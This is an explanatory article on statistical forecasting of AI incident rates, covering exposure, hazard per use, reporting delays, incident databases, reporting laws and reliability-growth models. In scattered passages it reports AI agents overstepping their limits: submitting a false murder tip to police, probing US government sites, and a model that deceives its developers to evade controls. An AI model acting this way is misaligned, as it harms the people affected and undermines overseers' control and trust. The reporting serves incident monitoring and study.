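# Forecasting AI incident rates when developers control exposure

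## Incidents, exposure and hazard rates

Forecasting AI incident rates means estimating how many harmful events AI systems will cause over some future period, or how likely they are to cause at least one. Forecasters borrow statistical tools from survival analysis (the study of how long people or machines last before an event such as death or breakdown), seismology and software engineering. Unlike most earthquake forecasters, they must also account for the developer's decisions about when to release a system, who may use it and when to switch it off, because each decision changes the number of incidents to expect.

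An *incident*, in a broad sense, is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but record keepers differ on what counts. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard", and the organisation Globaia, summarising the OECD's terms in *The Risks*, lists near misses as hazards. If a driverless car stops just short of hitting a pedestrian, the event is an incident in the broad sense but a hazard under the OECD's terms. Any forecast of "incidents" therefore needs to name the record it refers to.

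### Three factors behind a recorded count

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, trace raw incident counts to the same three factors. The two teams share several members, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but the division is a standard one in epidemiology. The factors are:

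- *exposure*, which Mengesha and colleagues define as "the opportunity for harm to occur", counted in units such as sessions, users or miles;
- *hazard per use*, the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure;
- *reporting probability*, the chance that an incident which happened enters the record.

The simplest way to join them is to multiply:

expected recorded incidents = exposure × hazard per use × reporting probability

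Suppose that over one year use of a system doubles, the hazard per use falls by 30% and the probability that an incident is reported rises by 50%. The starting values in this table are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (sessions) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Hazard per use (incidents per million sessions) | 2 | 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| Expected incidents | 20 | 28 | × 1.4 |
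| Reporting probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | × 1.5 |
| Expected recorded incidents | 4 | 8.4 | × 2.1 |

Recorded incidents rose 2.1-fold even though each session became safer. Total harm still grew by 40% because use grew faster than safety improved. The hazard per use matters to a person deciding whether to use the system, while the 28 incidents matter to a hospital or court that deals with the consequences.

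A rise in recorded incidents does not by itself show whthe hazard rate changed. A 2.1-fold rise is consistent with the changes in the table, and equally consistent with a system that became 2.1 times as dangerous while use and reporting stayed constant. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of a doubling of reported harms, which could come from more frequent failures, better reporting, better detection or a doubling of deployment. Each explanation calls for a different policy.

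Choosing the unit of exposure is difficult. Santoro compares three units for AI in hospitals: model outputs, clinical decisions made after an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms give a far lower rate per output than per patient encounter. For this reason, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators should include exposure in the definition of what they measure rather than correct for it afterwards.

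When nobody publishes usage figures, analysts use proxies that vary widely in quality. Abraham and colleagues could divide driverless-car incidents by the autonomous miles that companies report to California. For deepfakes, they had to build an index from the number of users who had bookmarked eight open-source software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of each bookmark every 24 months. That index measures interest in the tools, which may not closely track the number of fake videos in circulation.

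As a worked example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm between US users and chatbots ended with the chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. For exposure, they multiplied estimates of weekly users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They took the hazard from OpenAI's tests of how often its models answered such conversations badly. On these estimates, exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so harm per exposure fell to about 55% of its 2024 level.

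Most of that fall followed model changes. The team estimated the share of bad replies at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated that model. The result depends heavily on the assumption that users and chatbots on other platforms behave like those on ChatGPT. When the team allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in its harm estimates and 1.5 in its exposure estimates, it assigned a 59% probability to exposure having risen while harm per exposure fell, and 32% to the trends being too uncertain to classify.

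*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, also suggests that recorded incidents per use are falling across AI as a whole. It compares an index of AI usage with an index of incidents and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. However, the incident index combines realised harms, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in lawsuits, and the usage index is based mainly on consumer products. The comparison also does not give the hazard per use for any particular system.

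### From an expected count to a probability

An expected count of 4 does not mean that four incidents will occur. The usual model for the scatter around the expectation is the *Poisson process*, which rests on two assumptions that Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, spells out for earthquakes. Events occur independently of one another, so that a recent event makes the next neither more nor less likely, and the chance of two events in a very short interval is negligible. The basic version adds that the rate stays constant. If μ is the expected count for a period, then

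P(exactly *k* events) = e^(−μ) μ^k / *k*!

P(at least one event) = 1 − e^(−μ)

The second formula follows from the first because the probability of no events is e^(−μ). The US Geological Survey (USGS) page *What is earthquake hazard?* applies it to a house on a 100-year floodplain. Over 50 years, the expected number of floods is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Baker notes that when μ is below about 0.1, the probability nearly equals μ. For example, an expected count of 0.05 gives a probability of 4.9%.

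The model also shows how little we can learn from a small count. If the expected number of recorded incidents stayed at 4 a year, about one year in twenty would still have 8 or more.

Seismologists nearly always assume a Poisson process, Baker writes, because the equations are simple, the model seems to match most observations and more complicated models rarely change the result much. The simplicity carries over to AI. The constant rate plainly does not, because the number of users can grow tenfold within months. The remedy is to let the rate vary with time. The *intensity* is the expected number of incidents per unit of time at a given moment, given what has happened so far. For recorded incidents it is the product from the previous section, taken moment by moment:

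λ(*t*) = exposure per unit of time × hazard per use × reporting probability, all at time *t*

Adding up λ(*t*) over the period gives μ. If the path of λ(*t*) is fixed in advance, the count still follows the Poisson formula, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−μ).

Suppose a developer tries out a model for three months at 1 million sessions a month, then opens it to the public for the remaining nine months of the year at 10 million a month. The hazard stays at one incident per 100 million sessions, and every incident is recorded. Someone who assumed that the trial's monthly usage would last all year would expect 0.12 incidents and an 11% chance of at least one. The actual plan involves 93 million sessions, which raises the expected count to 0.93 and the chance to 61%, although the model is equally safe in both calculations.

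The Poisson formula does not hold when an incident changes later exposure, for instance when a developer cuts off access after the first incident, because the events are then no longer independent.

### Three meanings of "hazard"

The word "hazard" is confusing because the fields that supply the methods use it to mean different things. In survival analysis, a hazard is a rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens now to someone or something it hasn't happened to yet. In this sense, a 90-year-old has a higher hazard of death than a 30-year-old. Hazard per use is the same kind of rate, measured per session or per mile instead of per unit of time. If it is constant at *h*, the chance of getting through *x* units of exposure without an incident is e^(−*hx*), the Poisson formula for zero events.

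Seismologists map hazard as a probability, which USGS describes as the probability that ground motion at a site will exceed a stated amount in 50 years. This is called an *exceedance probability*, and in AI forecasting the stated amount can be a number of incidents or a degree of severity. The Poisson formula converts exceedance probabilities into rates. For example, a 5% chance in 50 years corresponds to an annual rate of about 0.00103, or once in 975 years on average.

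In the OECD's vocabulary, a hazard is an event that could have done harm or still might. USGS's glossary series, *The EarthWord*, also defines a hazard as an event with the potential to cause harm, so the agency uses the word both for the earthquake and for the probability of shaking. A sentence such as "AI hazards doubled" could mean that each use became twice as risky, that a probability doubled or that a database logged twice as many near misses.

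### What developers control

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) catalogues ways a developer can restrict a model after release. These include blocking individual users, limiting prompts, tools and applications, filtering outputs, and shutting the model down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds choices made at release, such as rolling the model out gradually or giving access only to selected users. Neither work sorts these controls by the factor they act on, so the sorting below is an inference from how each control works.

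| Lever | Exposure | Hazard per use |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Changes | Unchanged, unless the developer uses a delay to add safeguards |
| Access tiers | Changes | Changes, because the mix of users differs |
| Usage caps | Changes | Mostly unchanged, but lower if the cap prevents long autonomous runs |
| Permitted tools | Mostly unchanged | Changes |
| Patches and output filters | Mostly unchanged | Changes |
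| Pause or shutdown | Falls to zero for that model | Unchanged on its return, unless the developer repairs it first |

Usage caps show why exposure and hazard rates are hard to separate. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of prompts its customers may send each hour. This increases exposure, but it also raises the hazard per prompt, because programs that run the model in a loop as an autonomous agent used to stall within minutes and now work. In this scenario, people soon use them for a political destabilisation campaign and to steal trade secrets.

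A delay can also change both exposure and the hazard per use. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Postponing a release only moves exposure to a later date unless work done in the meantime lowers the hazard per use.

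The developer's control has limits. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their scheme because nobody can enforce most of the restrictions once outsiders hold a copy. They also note that a shutdown may send customers to competitors, in which case some of the exposure moves elsewhere and the industry-wide count falls by less than the company's own. Sometimes a government decides to restrict access. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* that a US directive of June 12, 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, so exposure fell further than the order required.

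### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Because developers can move exposure so far, a forecast has to state what it assumes about them. An *exposure plan* is a stated path of future use, such as a staged release or a usage cap. A *response rule* describes how the developer will change exposure or safeguards after incidents or test results. A *conditional forecast* gives the expected incidents, or their probability, for a stated plan and rule. An *unconditional forecast* also assigns probabilities to the plans and rules themselves and averages over them:

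P(at least one incident) = sum over plans of P(plan) × P(at least one incident, given the plan)

The invented model described earlier has one incident per 100 million sessions. The conditional forecast is 61% if the developer opens the model to the public after three months, 11% if it keeps the model at trial scale all year and zero if it cancels the release. If a forecaster gives these plans probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the unconditional forecast is 34%. Averaging the expected counts before applying the Poisson formula would give 39%, which is too high. Uncertainty about the plan spreads the possible counts more widely than a Poisson process with a known rate would, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

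Incident forecasts conditional on a release plan are useful to a developer choosing among plans or a regulator deciding which to allow. An insurer that must set a premium today, with no say in the release, needs an unconditional forecast. The unconditional forecast has an extra source of error, because a forecaster can estimate the hazard per use perfectly and still be far off by misjudging which plan the developer will choose.

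Public statements give only part of a developer's response rule. Boston 25 News, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI had halted training for the second time in three months, both times after disclosures about its agents' behaviour. The company said that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. A forecaster can infer that serious incidents make a pause more likely. But the statement gives no threshold for stopping or length for the pause, and it covers only training, so the pause does not change the use of models already on the market. OpenAI had also introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour in its models. This affects the third factor, the reporting probability, and could raise the recorded number of incidents while the pause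 lowers the actual number.

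## What the incident records count and what they leave out

Most published counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Both compile incidents from news stories, but in different ways.

AIID relies on volunteers to send in articles, court filings and social media posts about "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and on human editors to merge stories about the same event into one entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so a few active contributors can change the count.

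The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is automated. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and other news. The hazard category is broad. In November 2026, it included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years.

| | AIID | AIM |
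|---|---|---|
| Total in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Latest figure | Entry number 1697 (about 20 September 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (mid-November 2026) |

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, takes its yearly counts from AIID. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives the 2026 edition's figures as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55% to about 30 a month. AIM's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 over several months, so AIM counts roughly ten times as many incidents from much the same news.

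AIID's entry numbers allow a rough estimate of how many incidents from 2026 it has recorded. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the AIID editor Atherton (2026) gave 1361 as the last number issued by the end of January. By about 20 September, the newest entry on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697. That makes 336 new entries, but many concern older events. Of the 148 entries that Atherton listed for May to July, 91 have dates in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 between 2020 and 2024, while 4 have no date. If the same share held for all 336, about 207 would be incidents from 2026. This estimate leaves out January incidents that editors had already entered, and it will grow as they add more.

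### What journalists and editors pick up

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it on. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. The reporting probability is the product of the chances of passing each filter. If each of the six filters let through half the incidents that reached it (an invented figure), only 1 in 64 would enter the record. Raising one filter from 50% to 75% would then increase the count by half, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

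The filters favour sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers over slow or diffuse harm. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for about 1.3% of AIM's incidents and 4.2% of AIID's, according to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Editors' interests also affect what gets recorded. About 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

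Missing developer names also make it harder to model one developer's incidents. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that more than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. News stories about a fake-video scam on Facebook name Meta, but rarely the tool that made the video. Nobody can divide such incidents by the right company's usage to get a rate.

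Other fields have measured the probability that an incident is reported, but no comparable figure exists for AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation reporting systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. To estimate the true number of events, an analyst would multiply the aviation count by about 1.1 and the fraud count by about 21.

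Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. If one list held 100 incidents, another held 80 and 40 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The method assumes the lists are independent, but AIID and AIM probably share many news sources, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

### Late reports and later additions

Before an incident enters a database, someone has to disclose it and an editor has to add it. Both steps can take months or years. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a false murder tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on October 9, 83 days later. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI took months to find or disclose two incidents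 that it rated "critical". Many more disclosures may follow, since Parekh's *AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Editors can take even longer. AIID entry 1690, from September 2026, is based on a local news story from October 2022.

Because of these delays, recent months seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. The usual correction divides a recent count by the share of incidents normally recorded within that time. If 60% are recorded within six months (again an invented figure), a month half a year ago with 30 recorded incidents should eventually have about 50. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists AIID's chart of the time between each incident and its first news report, but the chart leaves out the time between the news report and the database entry.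 That second delay is hard to model when editors add old cases in bursts, as Atherton did for Kosovo.

Totals for past years keep rising, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. In January 2026, Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* put AIID's total for 2025 at 346. By April, the AI Index had 362. Editors added another 41 incidents from 2025 between May and July, which would bring the total to about 403.

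Comparisons between years are fairest when both counts were made equally soon after the year ended. The AI Index figures roughly meet this condition. *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (Wanyoike, 2025) shows that the Index had already published its count of 233 for 2024 in its 2025 edition. The 55% rise therefore compares two counts, each made a few months after its year ended. Comparing 403 with 233 would exaggerate the growth, because AIID has added incidents to 2024 as well.

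### Entries that are not single events

An entry can represent one injury or thousands. Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users is a single AIID entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries for 2025. Using a language model, they estimated that those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries that described general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

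AIM can also overcount. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can become a new incident. The same search in AIM gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

A rate model should therefore treat the number of entries separately from the number of harms per entry. If 100,000 harms were independent Poisson events, the total would typically vary by only about 316, or 0.3%. But in AIID's self-harm data, the total depends almost entirely on whether one or two very large entries appear.

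Specialised records can be more careful about evidence but still have the selection problem. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a list of cyberattacks in which attackers used or probably used AI, grades the evidence for each case. It listed 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 by November 17. Only 57 of its 289 attacks since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers, and its compilers say they count published reports, not attacks.

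### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reports could provide a count that does not depend on journalists, as crash filings already do for driverless cars. Mengesha and colleagues summarised the main laws on general AI incidents as they stood in May 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Duty to publish the reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | None | Adopted June 2024 |
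| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | None | Adopted June 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | None | Signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | None | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |

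The thresholds for reporting an incident are high. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU Act and SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A catastrophe counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. However, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm has followed.

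SB 53 also applies its thresholds to a "single incident" and has no rule for adding up small ones. Gomez and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might fall below a reporting threshold even though the total harm was severe. Legal reports will therefore count a much smaller and more severe set of events than AIID does, and a forecaster cannot join the two series.

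Neither Mengesha and colleagues nor Gomez and colleagues describe a duty in these laws to disclose how much people use a system. Article 72 of the EU Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models require companies to collect data on their systems after release, but set no method for analysing it. Without usage figures, even an official with every incident report could not calculate the hazard per use.

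Enforcement is changing quickly. *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reported that the EU AI Office sent its first requests under the AI Act to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, over breaches by their agents. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* described an October 10 order from a new White House task force requiring AI companies to report out-of-control agents to federal authorities at once. In November, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that would require rapid incident reports.

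Each new reporting duty could make recorded incidents jump on the day it takes effect, so a rate model should let the reporting probability change on that date. Reporting could also fall in some places. Wei and Heim note that the threat of fines can discourage people from using voluntary reporting systems.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Since the raw counts have so many faults, Mengesha and colleagues use them only as a minimum. They first ask how many harmful events occur in a given period among specified people or systems in a situation that exposes them to harm. Analysts then estimate harm and exposure for two periods, using direct measurements where they can, then proxies, then expert judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree, they give no estimate. The trends in harm and exposure together determine the classification.

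| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The self-harm case described earlier came out as "Mitigating". In millions of conversations, harm per exposure fell from 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 in 2024 to 4 / 12 = 0.33 in 2025, a drop of 44%. (The paper prints the division of the two trends upside down, as 3 / 1.7, though its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

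This result depends much less on the user numbers than it seems to. Because the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed share of bad replies, dividing by exposure again leaves only that share:

harm per exposure = (exposure × share of bad replies) / exposure = share of bad replies

If 0.3% of users had such conversations each week instead of 0.15%, both counts would double and the ratio would stay the same. User numbers affect the ratio only by giving some months more weight than others. Usage was highest late in 2025, after OpenAI had updated its models, so weighting every month equally would raise the year's average share of bad replies from 33% to 40%.

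The estimates depend almost entirely on the bad-reply shares, which come from OpenAI tests that used deliberately challenging conversations. If models handle ordinary conversations better, the true number of harmful conversations is well below the estimates. The 44% fall would still hold only if replies to ordinary conversations improved in the same proportion. OpenAI published no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% share for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

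If OpenAI's tests reflect real use, the downward direction of the trend is fairly secure, but the size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on whether other chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT. Suppose 40% of conversations in 2025 took place on other platforms, where the share of bad replies stayed at 60%. The overall share would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60% = 44%, and harm per exposure would have fallen by 27%. To cancel the improvement entirely, every reply in the conversations on other platforms would have had to be bad.

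The team gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, which is lower than the probability its simulation implies. With the team's error ranges, the published formulas give roughly an 82% chance that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell ("Mitigating") and a 14% chance that both rose ("Escalating"). The team subtracted the smaller figure from the larger and counted only the remaining 68% as classifiable. It divided that 68% in the original proportions, giving 58.6% to "Mitigating" and 9.8% to "Escalating", and labeled the other 31.6% "Unclassifiable". The simulation also draws errors in harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated one from the other.

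### When the proxy does not follow the harm

To study wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, Mengesha and colleagues measured exposure by the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology. The last survey dated from 2020, so they extrapolated to 25% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. This proxy doesn't account for how many searches each jurisdiction's police run, and police searches on one commercial system doubled over the same period. The team left the case unclassified.

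Deliberate attacks are harder to count, because attackers do not declare their attempts and victims may never notice the failed ones. The team asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches after cyberattacks that used AI, but no source recorded which breaches involved AI. Verizon's annual reports showed breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees falling from 117 to 50 between the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large firms may be noise, because most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size and Verizon's contributors change each year.

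Exposure was just as uncertain. The team estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 firms were large enough to qualify, but that number gives little information about how often each was attacked. The team declined to classify the case because it had no reliable trend in harm or exposure.

The team could at least tell that harm from deepfake investment scams had probably risen. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud grew by a factor of 1.5, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the true share is probably higher, since many victims cannot tell how a scammer made a video. The team had no figure for how many scam attempts people saw.

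The choice of exposure measure can reverse the conclusion. The share of US adults who use the internet has stayed at about 96% since 2023, so by that measure exposure was flat and harm per exposure rose by about 50%. If exposure is instead measured by scam attempts, and those doubled (an invented figure), harm per attempt fell by 25%. The team thought it more likely that attempts had grown faster than losses, which would make the case "Mitigating", but it didn't have good enough data to support that guess.

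## A rate model with use as an input

Anyone who knows how many incidents a system caused in a period, and how much people used it, can forecast incidents for a planned level of use. The simplest model is the intensity formula given earlier, with the reporting probability counted as part of the hazard per use:

λ(*t*) = *x*(*t*) × *h*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is exposure per unit of time and *h*(*t*) is the hazard per use. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) applied this model to driverless cars in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. Exposure was miles driven, and the events were disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software.

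To estimate the hazard, analysts usually fit a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count. For a period with total exposure *E* and expected count μ,

log μ = log *E* + α + β*z*

where *z* describes the period, for instance 0 while version 1 of a model is running and 1 while version 2 is. Then e^α is the hazard per use of version 1, and e^β is the ratio of version 2's hazard to version 1's. The term log *E* is an *offset*, meaning that its coefficient stays at 1 while the regression estimates the others. As a result, doubling the exposure always doubles the expected count. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) gives the example of insurance: if two policies are alike except that one has been active twice as long, it should have twice the expected number of claims.

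### A forecast for a new version

Suppose a developer ran each of two versions for one quarter, with these invented results.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 million | 10 million |
| Recorded incidents | 8 | 6 |
| Incidents per million sessions | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The rate ratio is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/8 + 1/6) = 0.54, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.86. Version 2 is probably safer, but its hazard could be from 14% to 90% lower. The relative width of this interval depends only on the incident counts, so it would be the same if both versions had served a hundred times as many sessions with the same 14 incidents.

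If the developer expects 25 million sessions next quarter, all on version 2, the forecast is 25 × 0.6 = 15 incidents, where 0.6 is the rate per million sessions. Ignoring the version change and pooling the data, with 14 incidents over 14 million sessions, would give a forecast of 25.

If the hazard were known to be exactly 0.6 per million, the Poisson formula would give a 95% range of 8 to 23 incidents. But the estimate of 0.6 comes from only six incidents. A common way to account for this uncertainty is to give the hazard a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive values. Here its mean is 0.6 and its shape parameter is 6, the number of incidents observed. Averaging the Poisson formula over this distribution raises the variance of the incident count from 15 to 15 + 15²/6 = 52.5 and widens the 95% range to 4 to 32. The chance of 24 or more incidents rises from 2% to 12%.

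Uncertainty about the hazard does not average out with more use. At 250 million sessions, the expected count would be 150, with a standard deviation of about 12 from random scatter and about 61 from uncertainty about the hazard.

The forecast also takes the 25 million sessions as given, which would be wrong if the developer cut access after the first few incidents.

### Letting the hazard per use change

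The version term in the regression lets the hazard jump on a known date, which suits developers because they know when they released each version. Its weakness is that a new version starts with no incidents, so the forecast for that version depends on how closely it resembles the last one.

If a developer makes many small changes, a smooth trend may fit better. Replacing *z* with time in months multiplies the hazard by e^β every month. Abraham and colleagues fitted a more elaborate trend to 296 deepfake incidents from AIID, using their index of software bookmarks as the exposure:

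log μ(*t*) = log *E*(*t*) + α + β₁*t* + β₂*t*² + β₃ × media attention

Media attention, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", partly accounts for changes in reporting. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (*p* = 0.12).

From February to September 2025, AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data, but the team concluded that incidents per unit of exposure had returned to their baseline. Their measure does not support this, because it compares the actual count with the prediction of a fitted model that already includes an accelerating trend. A result near zero shows only that incidents were on that trend. Between March 2017 and June 2020, there were about 0.2 incidents a month. The exposure index runs from 10 to 100, so even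 if exposure was at its minimum then and its maximum in 2025, the rate per unit of the index rose at least fivefold.

A hazard can also change with age. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, Shaffer and Voicu (2026) studied how soon attackers exploit software vulnerabilities after publication. They fitted a Weibull curve, in which the hazard is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1), to 1,362 entries in a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. They estimated *k* at 0.605, so the hazard on day 90 is about a sixth of the hazard on day 1. They attribute the fall to attackers moving on to newer targets and defenders installing patches. The hazard from known ways around an AI model's safeguards might fall similarly, but the study's data do not cover it.

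When nobody knows the date of a change, an algorithm can search for *changepoints*. The one Abraham and colleagues used divides a series into segments with different averages and applies a penalty for each extra segment, so that it does not split the series at every random fluctuation. The number of segments depends on the penalty the analyst chooses. For the deepfake series, penalties from 3 to 7.5 gave three segments, the last starting in March 2022. Penalties of 1 to 2.5 gave five, and penalties of 8 to 10 gave two.

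A changepoint in raw counts may have nothing to do with the hazard. When the same team ran the algorithm on collisions reported by the driverless-car company Cruise, it found a break near October 2023, when Cruise suspended operations. Monthly collisions fell from between six and eight to almost none because the cars had stopped driving.

### When engineers fix faults

Software engineers have long used *reliability growth models*, in which failures become rarer as people find and fix faults. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the expected number of failures after *x* units of use is

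*a*(1 − e^(−*bx*))

and the hazard per use is *ab*e^(−*bx*). The total approaches a limit, *a*, as the faults run out, and *b* controls how quickly they surface. In the Crow-AMSAA model, which came out of US Army equipment testing, the expected number is

*cx*^β

and the hazard is *c*β*x*^(β−1). If β is below 1, the hazard falls with use, but the total has no upper limit. This is the same type of curve that Shaffer and Voicu used for the age of vulnerabilities.

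The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. All three curves in this table are consistent with version 2's six incidents in 10 million sessions. The parameters are invented, and *x* is in millions of sessions.

| Model | Parameters | Hazard per million after 10 million sessions | Expected incidents in the next 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.6 | 0.60 | 15 |
| Crow-AMSAA | *c* = 1.02, β = 0.77 | 0.46 | 9.7 |
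| Goel-Okumoto | *a* = 15.2, *b* = 0.05 | 0.46 | 6.6 |

The two growth models agree on the past total and the present hazard, but one forecasts almost 50% more incidents than the other. Six incidents are far too few to choose between them.

Even hundreds of events may not be enough to distinguish between growth curves. Hong and colleagues fitted three curves, including a Weibull curve that has Goel-Okumoto as a special case, to each of four companies' disengagements in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For Waymo, which had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, the three curves fitted almost equally well. The best curve also differed between companies. Rates at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI fell over the two years, while Zoox's stayed at about 0.6 per thousand miles.

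Pony AI's fitted rate fell the most, from about 10 events per thousand miles to 0.1. But all its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little, so the high starting rate is unreliable. A more flexible curve, made by smoothly joining short pieces, fitted better for every company except Zoox. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), which uses the same kind of data, also finds that simple growth curves fit poorly when the plot of cumulative events bends.

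Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that extrapolating a curve is not a sound basis for a safety claim, even if the curve fits well. They had successfully used growth models to forecast Waymo's disengagements and still recommend them for planning road tests, but they caution that a downward trend does not mean every update is an improvement. The forecast that matters for safety is the one made just after the latest update, and past data cannot show whether that update made the system worse.

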